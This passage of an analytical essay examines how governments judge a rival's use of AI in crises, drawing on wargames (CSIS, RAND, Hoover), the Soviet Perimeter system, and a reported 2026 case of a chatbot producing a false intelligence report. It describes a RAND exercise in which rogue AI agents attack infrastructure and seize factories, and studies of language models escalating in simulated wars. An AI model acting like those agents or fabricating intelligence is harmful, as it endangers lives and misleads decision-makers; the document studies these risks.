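The threshold is the loss from striking divided by the loss from waiting against a heavily reliant rival. If the loss from striking is 12 instead of 6, the threshold exceeds 100 percent, and no belief about AI can justify a strike. War between nuclear powers would be so destructive that this may usually be true of a deliberate first strike. Less damaging acts, such as jamming a data link or disabling a server, have a much lower threshold, so errors about reliance are more likely to affect decisions about them. A state can also raise its threshold by making itself less vulnerable. If dispersing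 its forces reduced the loss from waiting from 10 to 7 while the loss from striking stayed at 6, the threshold would rise to about 86 percent, and even the mirror-imaging state in the example would wait.

American ignorance of Perimeter appears to have done no harm, since the United States never tried to destroy the Soviet leadership. The system may even have made both countries safer. Hoffman told ABC News that a Soviet leader who had switched it on could wait to see whether a radar warning was only a flock of geese. Blair agreed in the same article that Perimeter made a launch on false warning less likely, though in 1993 he had stressed that the risk of an accidental launch was unknowable and would increase in a crisis.

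That luck might not have lasted through a limited war. RAND lists a false indication of attack by the Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear conflict. When asked whether an earthquake might set the system off, Korobushin answered that officials would activate it only in a crisis. But in a crisis, a single nuclear explosion together with an attack on communications in Moscow could have met the system's conditions. American planners who had never heard of Perimeter would not have known to avoid that combination.

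## Wargames on a rival's use of AI

Governments rarely disclose how they judged a rival's AI during a crisis, so researchers invent crises and watch people make that judgement. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs crisis simulations at the Hoover Institution, defines a wargame as having human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. The crisis in such games is simulated, and usually the AI is too, so they are better evidence of how people reason about a rival's machines than of what a government would do.

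### The CSIS game

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the game that comes closest to testing what players believe about a rival's AI. In early 2023 the think tank's Futures Lab recruited 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised Green State, a nuclear power whose small ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with a second nuclear power, Purple State. CSIS used invented countries so that players would rely less on their opinions of China or Russia. It also scripted Purple's moves without telling the players, so the crisis worsened whatever they did.

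CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups in separate rooms. Both groups received the same account of the crisis, the military balance and Green's aims, which were to protect Orange and avoid a wider war. Only the intelligence estimate differed. One group learned how far Purple had built AI into its national security institutions and that the two sides were evenly matched. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how its leaders used it.

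In the first round nobody had fired on Green or Orange. Each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, with six each of diplomatic, informational, military and economic measures, graded from 1 (mildest) to 6 (harshest). In the second round Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing up to 20 of Orange's personnel and four Green advisers. Players picked a military response and said which part of Purple's battle network it should hit. A battle network is the chain of systems a force uses to find targets, pass on information, decide and strike.

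In the third round Purple attacked Green directly, hitting intelligence satellites, early-warning radars, bomber bases and ports that served submarines, and threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green struck again. In each round players also rated the risk that their response would lead to nuclear escalation.

| What CSIS compared | Purple's AI known | Purple's AI unknown | Significant difference? |
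|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of measure, round 1 | Several kinds combined | Several kinds combined | No |
| Harshness of measures, round 1 | 10 choices at level 1; 36% of choices at level 3 | 4 choices at level 1; 60% of choices at level 3 | No, on average |
| Part of Purple's network to attack | Mostly data processing and decision-making | Mostly weapons | No |
| Perceived nuclear risk, rounds 2 and 3 | Similar | Similar | No |
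| Military response, round 3 | Limited strikes | More aggressive conventional attack | Yes |

The players' discussions help explain the split in the first round. Players who knew about Purple's AI expected its sensors and software to notice a quiet gesture, so they thought a mild step could send a message while they looked for a way out of the crisis. Those who did not know chose firmer steps, partly to test how Purple would react. They also pressed harder for direct talks and mediation, and suggested moving ships and aircraft away from Purple.

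Both groups wanted more surveillance. Some players who knew little about Purple's AI worried that Purple would detect the extra aircraft and sensors and feel obliged to deploy forces in response, but they decided the information was worth the risk.

Players who knew about Purple's AI were less worried. They reasoned that a system trained on past deployments would treat increased surveillance as routine, since surveillance is common and war is rare. That holds for a system that only learns how often things happen. But developers of a warning system may consider a missed attack much worse than a false alarm and set the system to react to weak evidence. RYaN's lists, for example, were full of signs that were common in peacetime.

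Once fighting began, the group that knew about Purple's AI wanted to confuse the software that advised Purple's leaders, to slow the crisis down and give people time to respond. They were warier of attacking data centres, which are often next to power and telecommunications sites, because civilian deaths could draw Purple further into the war. The other group preferred to destroy weapons that could fire back. Physical strikes were quick and visible, and the group could see their value without understanding how Purple made decisions.

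Some of these players also feared that if Green cut Purple's communications, Purple's models would get no new information and might give worse advice. CSIS adds that blinding a nuclear rival could trigger a system like Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand".

By the third round, all the players regarded Purple as hostile. Those who knew about its AI still chose limited strikes, hoping to leave a way out that both Purple's leaders and their algorithms would recognise. Those who did not argued for "escalating to de-escalate", a heavy conventional blow meant to stop the fighting before it spread. They intended the extra force to make up for what they did not know. CSIS sees this as a possible new route to inadvertent escalation, in which a state tests a rival's systems to reduce its own uncertainty and makes the conflict worse.

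### How much 29 players can show

CSIS reads the lack of differences between the two groups in the early rounds as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The design cannot support that conclusion, because both groups faced a rival with AI. Testing that view would require a third group whose rival had no AI, which is one of the treatments CSIS would like to add.

The groups were also too small to rule out real differences. As a rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16 ÷ *d*² people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations. With 14 or 15 people in each group, the smallest difference CSIS had that chance of detecting was about 1.05 standard deviations. Behavioural researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect, so CSIS could easily have missed one.

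The significant result in the third round could be due to chance. The table covers six comparisons, because CSIS tested perceived nuclear risk separately in two rounds. If knowing about Purple's AI had no effect on any outcome, and each test independently had a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent.

The gap between 36 and 60 percent in the first round is weaker evidence than it looks. It reflects 14 of about 39 choices in one group and 23 of about 38 in the other. If every choice were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 3 percent of the time, and a gap as large as 10 against 4 about 9 percent of the time. But each player made three choices and had discussed the crisis with others in the same room, where one persuasive person could sway several votes. Picking out the most striking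 of six levels after seeing the results also makes it more likely to find a gap that arose by chance.

The third-round result is still worth taking seriously because the players' stated reasons fit it. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the value of a game played only once or twice lies partly in how players reach their decisions. In the CSIS discussions, experienced people treated their ignorance about a rival's AI as a reason to hit harder. A sample of 29 people, most of them American, can't show how often governments would do the same.

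The CSIS wargame compared players who had a correct estimate of Purple's use of AI with players who knew they had none, so it did not test the effect of a false estimate. A government that wrongly thinks its rival relies heavily on AI trusts its estimate and sees no need to probe. It would probably behave more like the informed group, choosing its targets carefully but on the basis of a mistake. The estimate in the game also described how widely Purple used AI, not how readily its commanders overruled the AI.

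Because Purple followed a script, the game also could not show how a rival would have responded to the harder blow. A live opponent might have backed down or taken it as the start of a campaign against its nuclear forces.

### RAND's game of 2020

RAND had already let the two sides react to each other in the wargame behind *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in a future East Asia where China was the strongest power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and all of them had AI and autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, the lead researcher, writes in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed would make escalation just as fast. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, later published an account of the game's moves.

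China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system. The attack achieved little, because China had not modernised its carriers much. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched.

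China next began a limited blockade of Japan. On the instructions of its AI, it sent one destroyer to close one port. The Americans saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft. Japan and the United States decided this was unacceptable and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard.

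These were the first deaths, and Wong recalled that it was "a different game after that". China fired missiles at the allied fleets near the islands, causing casualties. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if play had continued.

Japan and the United States mostly kept people in charge of decisions and sent machines into danger, whereas China gave many battlefield decisions to AI but still had people aboard its vessels. RAND considered China's arrangement much more likely to escalate, because machines leave people little time to intervene, and a government that loses a crew has a stronger reason to retaliate than one that loses a drone. The allies' arrangement was safer but left them reacting to China's decisions about when to escalate.

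The players misread one another in ways that are relevant to a real crisis. When a lone destroyer appeared off a single port, the Americans could not work out the purpose of the move, and the reasoning behind it was inside a Chinese AI system. China may have considered its attacks on unmanned ships and aircraft low-risk because they killed nobody, but the allies found them serious enough to justify sinking a manned submarine. The Americans also seem to have overestimated how much the carrier relied on AI, since their cyberattack targeted its link to an AI system it could do without, though they may have meant the attack only as a warning.

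According to RAND, the players also switched their systems to more or less autonomous modes to signal resolve. The allied ships' missile defences are one example, though RAND reports no Chinese reaction to the setting. An opponent cannot see how a ship's software is configured unless the owner announces it or the system fires.

RAND calls its report exploratory and recommends games with other scenarios. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation says that results depend on the participants, so a real conflict might unfold differently. RAND ran no comparison game without AI, so the blockade might have puzzled the Americans just as much if a Chinese admiral had thought of it. RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. In the published sequence, however, people on the allied side decided to sink the submarine after weighing several Chinese provocations, so the sequence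 is better evidence of escalation through misunderstanding than through speed.

### The Hoover Institution's games

A single game like RAND's does not show whether different players would have behaved differently. Rautenbach's *Play to prevent* (2025) argues for simpler games that researchers can run dozens or hundreds of times while changing one factor, such as whether a staff has AI decision support. He writes that much of what people believe about AI in nuclear crises rests on theory and historical analogy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) describes a discussion exercise in which groups compared four hypothetical worlds with different levels of AI and human oversight in nuclear command. Such an exercise can help planners notice possibilities they have missed, but it does not measure how often people choose one course over another.

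Schneider's games come closest to what Rautenbach wants. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a game about cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, with 580 players in about 115 teams over three years. Schneider told the Hoover Institution that escalation in the games came from misplaced confidence, not from the uncertainty and fear that many theorists would expect a cyber threat to nuclear command systems to cause.

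*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a later series of wargames, in which 214 people in 48 teams advised the American president during a crisis with China. Chinese militia boats were crowding an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, the teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers varied at random whether the weapon was accurate and whether its crew was well trained. In the second move, the president used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired and killed members of the militia. China then either sought to escalate or tried to preserve the status quo.

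China's posture had a significant effect on what the teams chose, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. Teams that had acted aggressively in the first move had a 94 percent probability of doing so again in the second. Teams that had begun with de-escalatory steps still had a 65 percent probability of acting aggressively after the misfire. Each comparison had only about 24 teams on either side, so a moderate effect of accuracy or training could have gone undetected.

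The series had about 300 participants when Schneider described its preliminary results to the Hoover Institution. Players did not trust the AI and hedged when they used it. They wanted some human oversight even when it made the system less efficient or effective.

Players made the same choice when they represented China. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes a session in autumn 2025 in which Keating, a journalist, joined a bipartisan group of Washington staff and China specialists. They played the vice-chairs of China's Central Military Commission, which commands its armed forces. Their naval commander asked to switch on an AI hub that could coordinate the defences of every ship in the region and had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests. They agreed, on condition that a person gave the final order to fire. Every group in the session kept that condition, however dangerous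 the crisis became. In the script the system malfunctioned anyway and killed American troops, and the two countries came close to war.

The players were Americans imagining Chinese generals, so their caution is evidence about Americans. An official who cited it as a forecast of Beijing's conduct would be mirror imaging. Nationality seems to affect how people play. In an earlier nuclear game, Schneider found that South American officers attacked an opponent's nuclear forces earlier and more readily than NATO officers did.

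Schneider says American players nearly always open by gathering intelligence and playing for time, which she calls throat-clearing. Another possible explanation for the first round of the CSIS game, then, is that both groups chose surveillance and diplomacy because Americans usually do, whatever they know about a rival's AI. Schneider also finds that expertise matters less in games about broad strategy, and that undergraduates play much as senior officials do. If so, the CSIS players' experience adds less to the credibility of the result than it seems to, and their nationality may do more to limit how widely it applies.

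### Ignorance, caution and false confidence

In both games, technical facts about AI did little to change players' broad strategy, whether the facts concerned Purple's systems in the CSIS game or the players' own weapon in the Hoover game. Players paid closer attention to what the other side did, and most wanted people to make the important decisions.

The results conflict on how people respond to uncertainty. Christopher Whyte, a researcher at Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU), ran a simulation in which almost 700 emergency-management and homeland-security professionals from the United States, Germany, Britain and Slovenia dealt with a foreign government's interference in an election in their country. Some participants faced human hackers, some faced hackers with AI assistance, and some learned that an AI program was directing the operation. According to the VCU Wilder School, the last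 group tended to doubt their training, hesitate and ask for more intelligence. A small minority, who believed that AI would eventually replace their profession, rushed ahead and took risks.

CSIS's players also asked for more intelligence when they did not understand Purple's AI, but in the third round they attacked harder. The stakes may explain the difference. Whyte's participants were not under attack, so they lost little by waiting. By the third round, CSIS's players had lost radars and aircraft, and they might have lost more with each hour they waited. If this explanation is right, uncertainty about a rival's AI makes leaders cautious early in a crisis and aggressive once they are under attack. Neither experiment tested this directly, because neither varied the stakes while holding knowledge of the AI constant.

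A second article by Whyte, which the VCU Wilder School summarises, used two simulations with military and policy professionals to compare no AI, AI as a decision-support tool and AI with authority to decide. Participants hesitated when the AI had authority, but when it only assisted them they behaved much as people do in a crisis without AI. The AI was the participants' own tool, so applying these findings to a rival is an inference. They suggest that a government might treat a rival as an ordinary opponent when the rival describes its AI as advisory, even if the rival's commanders accept nearly all the AI's advice.

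Schneider's result about misplaced confidence is the most relevant to false belief. It comes from cyber operations, but its reasoning could also apply to AI. If a government attacks a rival's data links because it is wrongly sure the rival cannot fight without software, it feels no uncertainty, so a game like CSIS's would not detect its mistake.

A better experiment would add two groups to the CSIS design. One would receive a confident report that Purple relied heavily on AI when it did not, and the other a confident report that Purple did not rely heavily on AI when it did. Live players would control Purple. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation, the rule of thumb calls for 64 participants in each of the four groups, or 256 in all. If teams of five made the decisions, as in Schneider's games, the experiment would need 1,280 people on Green's side alone, more than twice as many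 as Schneider and colleagues gathered in three years. Using individual players would require far fewer people, but it would remove team discussion, in which someone might question the report.

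## Telling a machine's mistake from a deliberate act

In the Hoover Institution's game about Taiwan, an American AI-enabled weapon misfired and killed members of a Chinese militia. China's response was scripted, so no player had to judge from the Chinese side whether an American had ordered the shot. A real government would have to make that judgement before responding, probably within hours and without access to the weapon. The public evidence on how it might do so comes from two survey experiments, a tabletop exercise and a near miss in 2026 that only anonymous sources have described in detail.

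### What the rival sees

Suppose software at a coastal headquarters mistakenly labels a rival's survey ship as a missile boat. An officer with four minutes to decide sees the label and approves a strike that kills six sailors. The rival's government soon knows the time, place, type of missile and number of dead. It does not know what label the officer saw, how certain the classification was or whether the officer hesitated, so it has at least three possible explanations for the strike.

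| Explanation | What the attacker's leaders wanted | What would prevent another attack | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered: they knew it was a survey ship | To hit this ship | A change in what they want or fear | Deter them or bargain with them |
| Mistaken: an officer believed it was a missile boat | To stop a real threat | Correct information | Show them what the ship was |
| Malfunctioning: the battery fired without approval | Nothing, since nobody chose the act | Switching the system off | Press them to switch it off |

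The wrong response can make matters worse. If the rival retaliates for a mistake, the officer's headquarters will conclude that the ship was dangerous after all. If the rival sends only a polite correction after an ordered attack, the attacker's leaders learn that they can kill six sailors without retaliation.

Because an officer approved the strike on the survey ship, it would be inadvertent escalation, not accidental escalation. The officer's government could honestly say only that the officer had meant to fire at something else, which is harder to believe than a claim that nobody had meant to fire.

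Leaders who order an attack usually prepare for retaliation by sending ships out of port or alerting air defences, so a lack of preparation points towards a mistake or a malfunction. But in a crisis many forces are already on alert. After an unintended strike, the attacker's forces will also prepare for retaliation, and the rival may think they are preparing a second strike.

Analysts also tend to treat repetition as a sign of intent, but machines running the same software can repeat a mistake by accident. Suppose each of three batteries has a 1 percent chance of misidentifying a ship on a given day. If their errors are independent, as those of three separate crews nearly would be, the chance that all three err on the same day is 0.01³, or one in a million. If all three run the same program, and a fault that affects every copy appears on one day in a hundred, the chance is about 1 percent,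 ten thousand times higher. An analyst who expects machines to err as people do would conclude that somebody had planned the three attacks. Jervis described a habit of assuming that a rival's conduct is centrally controlled, which would encourage the same conclusion.

### Two experiments on American experts

*Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports two survey experiments that gave groups of American national security experts different versions of a story and compared their answers. The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. They also thought an accident in which a rival's weapon killed American troops deserved retaliation more when the weapon was AI-enabled than when the accident involved only human operators.

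Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg conclude that practitioners are less forgiving of AI systems than of people who make similar errors. This comparison does not show that most of the experts surveyed wanted to retaliate. The finding would hold if support for retaliation rose from 20 percent after a human error to 30 percent after an AI error, or from 60 to 70 percent, but only in the second case would a majority favour retaliation. The experts were also all American, and they answered a questionnaire without having to put anyone in danger.

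The accident experiment may still understate the danger, because the experts knew they were judging an accident, while a real government would not know it was one. If people want to punish a machine's error even when they know nobody intended it, doubt about the rival's intentions would make them want to punish it more.

The harsher judgement has several plausible explanations. One is algorithm aversion, or unwarranted distrust of machines. Another is that if an exhausted sailor fires by mistake, people can blame the sailor, but if software fires by mistake, they may blame the leaders who deliberately put it on a warship. The experts may also have expected the error to recur, since a navy can remove a bad sailor, but a bad program may be running on many ships. Or they may have thought retaliation would discourage the rival from fielding weapons it had not tested properly.

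These reasons matter in a crisis because each implies a different way to calm the victim. If the experts feared a repeat, withdrawing the weapon should have made them more forgiving. If they blamed reckless leaders, evidence of careful testing should have helped. If they simply disliked machines, neither would have made much difference. Researchers could test these explanations by adding a sentence to the story, such as "the rival has since taken the weapon out of service", for some respondents and not others.

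The same distrust could prevent a war if experts applied it to the intelligence finding. If they hesitated to act on a machine's analysis, someone would have time to check it. But they would hesitate for this reason only if they knew that a machine did the analysis.

### "The machine did it" as an excuse

With an audience like these experts, a government whose weapon had failed could fare worse by blaming the software than by blaming a sailor, so it would have a reason to hide the AI's part in the accident. If it did, it couldn't warn others about the fault, and the victim would be left trying to understand an attack that made no sense as a human decision.

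A deliberate attacker can also easily blame its software. Suppose 30 percent of the unexplained attacks in a crisis are caused by software faults, and every government whose software has failed says so. If every deliberate attacker also blames its software, the victim learns nothing from the excuse and still puts the chance of a fault at 30 percent.

Now suppose the victim makes a demand that is harder to accept, such as withdrawing the weapon and letting foreign experts read its logs, and that only one deliberate attacker in five would agree. If every honest government agreed, agreement would raise the chance of a real fault to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 68 percent. But the logs would reveal how the weapon finds its targets, so many honest governments would refuse. If half of them did, agreement would raise the chance only to 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.14), or about 52 percent. Refusal would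 lower it to 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.56), or about 21 percent, so an honest government that kept its secrets would look guiltier than if nobody had asked for the logs.

International law offers a government little protection either. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, considers whether online algorithms that distort a country's public debate can count as foreign interference when no foreign power directed them. It notes that the rule against intervening in other states' affairs assumes purposeful acts attributable to a state, while algorithms have no motive. The same argument would be weak for a weapon, because a private company can run an algorithm that no state controls, whereas a missile battery belongs to armed forces whose commanders deployed it. Even if a government plausibly denies intending the deaths, it cannot claim that somebody else caused them.

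Governments have disbelieved a rival's claim of error even when no AI was involved. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington apologised and said the CIA had used outdated maps while trying to locate a Yugoslav arms agency. Beijing rejected the explanation because it found it hard to believe that a country with such good intelligence could make so crude a mistake. A government that boasts about its AI would meet the same disbelief if it blamed an attack on a machine's mistake.

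### The Chinese ship of spring 2026

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September 2026, describes an American error that nearly caused such an incident. In the spring, during the war with Iran, the American military circulated a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Commanders began planning to intercept the ship.

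The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command, which runs the American military's elite units. The analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and similar material) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Shortly before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called the operation off.

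CNN relied on four anonymous sources, who did not all describe the same things. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces CNN's passage on who said what.

| Claim | Who made or confirmed it |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four anonymous sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two of the four, one of whom also described the boarding party |
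| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| What the ship was really carrying | Nobody; CNN could not find out |
| Any of the above, on the record | No American or Chinese official |

Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters from which the manifest intelligence came, answered CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official declined to discuss specific intelligence reports or alleged plans, but said the Pentagon was committed to rigorous verification of all intelligence. The refusal is poor evidence either way if the Pentagon would also refuse to discuss an invented story. On the same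 day, Donald Trump barred CNN and two other news organisations from the White House over what he called fake news, without saying whether CNN's article was a reason.

Four sources are better than one, but they may all have heard the same internal account. The claim that the episode almost started a war is one person's opinion. The sources described preparations but no final order to board, so it is uncertain how close the plan came to being carried out. CNN could not establish whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or one built for the government.

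The case also shows a limit of the caution that Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg measured. Their respondents could take the AI's part in the analysis into account, but the officers who received this report apparently could not, because the second use of AI had made it look like an ordinary intelligence product. The KGB's cables from London had a similar flaw in 1984, when a story from a British newspaper reached Moscow without its source. The American officials stopped when they learned about the chatbot, but they also learned then that the cargo identification was wrong, so it is unclear whether distrust of AI or the error itself changed their minds.

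Even a careful foreign reader could take the wrong lesson about American reliance on AI from the press. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) credits all four sources with the details about the boarding party and the aircraft. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says an analyst discovered the AI's role, whereas in CNN's account other officials discovered it when they examined the analyst's work. The difference matters because American checks work early if analysts catch their own errors, but late and perhaps by luck if others catch them while aircraft are already flying. The Jerusalem Post, drawing on CNN, also reports that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, so a Chinese analyst who had learned how one command checks its chatbots would know little about how another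 does.

### If the Americans had boarded the ship

No boarding took place. The following hypothetical assumes that an armed team landed on the ship, held the crew, searched the cargo and found nothing connected with nuclear weapons.

Beijing would have learned of the boarding quickly from the ship's owner or crew, and might have seen the preparations too. MizarVision, a Chinese company that analyses satellite and tracking data, says on its website that it located American weapons deployed in the Middle East before the war and exposed how carrier groups refuel, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Even if these promotional claims are true, the company would have seen aircraft and ships moving, but could not have seen an analyst typing a question about a manifest.

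Beijing would also have known, or could soon have found out, what the cargo was, which would have made the American explanation harder to believe. Officials who knew the ship carried nothing suspicious would have struggled to imagine that anyone sincerely thought otherwise, just as Robert McFarlane struggled in 1984 to imagine that Moscow feared an American attack.

Beijing could have read the operation as coercion. In the middle of a war with Iran, the Americans had stopped a Chinese ship in front of the whole region, and Beijing might have inferred that they meant to frighten China out of trading with Tehran. The operation itself would have supported this reading, since nobody launches aircraft and a boarding party by accident, and someone would in fact have ordered it.

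Chinese officials could also have suspected a pretext. *Chinese Cargo Ships Clandestinely Gather Signals Intelligence* (Trevithick, 2026) describes a report that China uses its commercial fleet for spying. The article appeared in September, months after the episode, but if the report is right, some officials in Beijing already knew about the practice in the spring. If this ship had carried listening equipment, they would probably have concluded that the Americans had come for it and invented the nuclear story as cover. They could have reached that conclusion even if no American had known about the equipment.

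A third possibility was that a regional command had acted without permission from Washington. This would have made American policy look less threatening, but raised the worry that Washington did not fully control its forces. Beijing would have had little evidence for this explanation, and a government that assumes central control would seldom consider it for long.

The last reading was an honest error. Beijing would have needed American help to reach that conclusion, because the evidence was in a chatbot's records and in classified databases. Washington might have admitted to bad intelligence without mentioning AI, but Beijing would have remembered hearing a similar explanation after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. If Washington had mentioned the chatbot, it would have had to explain how the program combined intercepted communications with public data, which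 might have revealed what it was intercepting. Chinese officials might still have dismissed the story as too convenient.

The boarding would have been both a deliberate act and the result of a machine's mistake. Commanders ordered it, but a program's error had left them mistaken about the cargo. An investigator would have found evidence of both an order and a fault.

The Americans' conduct after the boarding might have been better evidence than their statements. A prompt release, no further boardings and a private message within hours would have fitted an error better than coercion. But the same error could also have shaped that conduct. If the search found nothing, a team that trusted the intelligence might have assumed that the crew had hidden the components, and it might have held the ship for days. Beijing would have seen that as harassment.

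We can only guess how Beijing would have reacted. According to Europa Press, by 19 September it had not commented on the near miss or said whether it had known about the plans. Xi Jinping was due in Washington five days later, so Chinese officials had a reason to stay quiet whatever they knew. They would have had much less reason to stay quiet in the spring, with Chinese sailors under guard.

### Not knowing who attacked

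The problem is harder when the victim does not know who attacked. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise on this case, called "Robot Insurgency". RAND ran it four times over two months from the spring of 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former American officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each group spent two hours playing the senior members of the National Security Council and had to advise the president on how to respond.

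In the first turn, a cyberattack had hit self-driving cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were under way around the world. The players received no information about who was responsible.

Every group argued about who was behind the attack, and the answer determined how they wanted to respond. If it was China, the players regarded the attack as an act of war that called for a forceful response, including moves to pre-empt China in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they might want a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI agent, a program acting outside anyone's control, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before it spread. The players saw that these responses were incompatible, since a government can hardly mobilise against China over Taiwan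 while asking for its close cooperation.

In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through digital systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories, and nobody knew their motives. All four groups now considered cooperation with China vital and wished the two governments had already set up a private channel for such an event.

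The exercise gives good evidence of how much depended on attribution, since the issue arose in all four runs with different people, but much weaker evidence of what a government would decide. Smith and colleagues drew their findings from notes on the discussions and do not report how many players blamed China, terrorists or an AI in the first turn. They also did not run a version in which the players knew from the start who was responsible. RAND held the sessions as part of a series on advanced AI, so the participants probably thought of a rogue program sooner than officials would on an ordinary day. Because every player was American, nobody represented a Chinese government that was suffering similar attacks and perhaps blaming Washington for them.

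The players said that one kind of uncertainty, not knowing whether more attacks were coming, would make them favour more aggressive responses. Players in the last round of the CSIS game who knew little about Purple's AI reacted in much the same way.

The players asked for a quick way to tell whether an AI agent had attacked by accident or because someone intended it to. Many doubted that the government could analyse an AI system fast enough without help from the companies that build them. Faster analysis would help more with evidence the United States can reach, such as malicious code on American networks, than with a foreign missile battery or headquarters, where the rival would control the program, its logs and the officers who used it.

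The groups also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, which they called no-regret responses. They listed stronger defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and plans to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. A government could take all these steps without accusing anybody, and they would give it time to investigate. But they would leave 26 deaths unanswered until the investigation ended, which took a week in the scenario. A president who had moved forces towards Taiwan during that week would have had to ask Beijing for help at the start of the next.

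## Using AI to judge a rival's intentions

Officials who cannot tell whether a rival intended an attack may ask their own AI systems. Language models can help analysts using the American Maven system to interpret an adversary's intent, and Johnson (2026) adds in *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* that the CIA has experimented with a chatbot that imitates world leaders. Governments do not publish such assessments, so almost all the evidence about them comes from simulated crises, and in most of these the models play the leaders.

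### How assumptions enter a model

Language models learn about war from written accounts. Scholars write more about crises that escalated than about crises that faded, because there is less to study when no war happens. Johnson argues that models therefore describe how a crisis could escalate more readily than how it could be defused. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) calls the difference between peacetime and crisis data a key challenge for AI in nuclear decision-making. A system trained on a rival air force's routine activity may have no data on how that force behaves when the rival's leaders fear an attack.

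Users add their own assumptions in the prompt, the written instructions they give a model. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models in a wargame among eight invented countries, with one model playing all eight in each game. Over 14 simulated days, each country chose from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. Every model escalated, sometimes suddenly, and the researchers found no pattern that would have let them predict when.

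Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran one version of this game with a small model, Mistral-7B. They added fewer than 50 words to the prompt, telling each country to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting. The average escalation score fell 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76. Reducing the randomness of the model's output, without changing the prompt, cut the score by 48 percent.

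Elbaum and Panter conclude that users can control a model's tendency to escalate, and that calls to restrict such models are therefore premature. Their result is less reassuring for a staff that wants to forecast a rival's actions. The added instruction went to every simulated country, so the staff could make the simulated rival peaceful with an instruction that the rival's real generals would not have received.

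A model's advice in a crisis can change with the name of the country it is advising. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same crises but varied which nuclear power they were advising. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea, but in only 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since the real countries have different doctrines, and Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias. They also tested advice to a state, not forecasts of what it would do. Still, a staff that had a model play North Korea would probably get a more dangerous opponent than if the model played another country in the same crisis, and might not realise that the name was the reason.

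### Newer models

In a 2024 game, Lamparth and colleagues had teams of experts advise an American president in a crisis, and they also gave the crisis to language models. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. The second weakness matters more for judging a rival's intentions.

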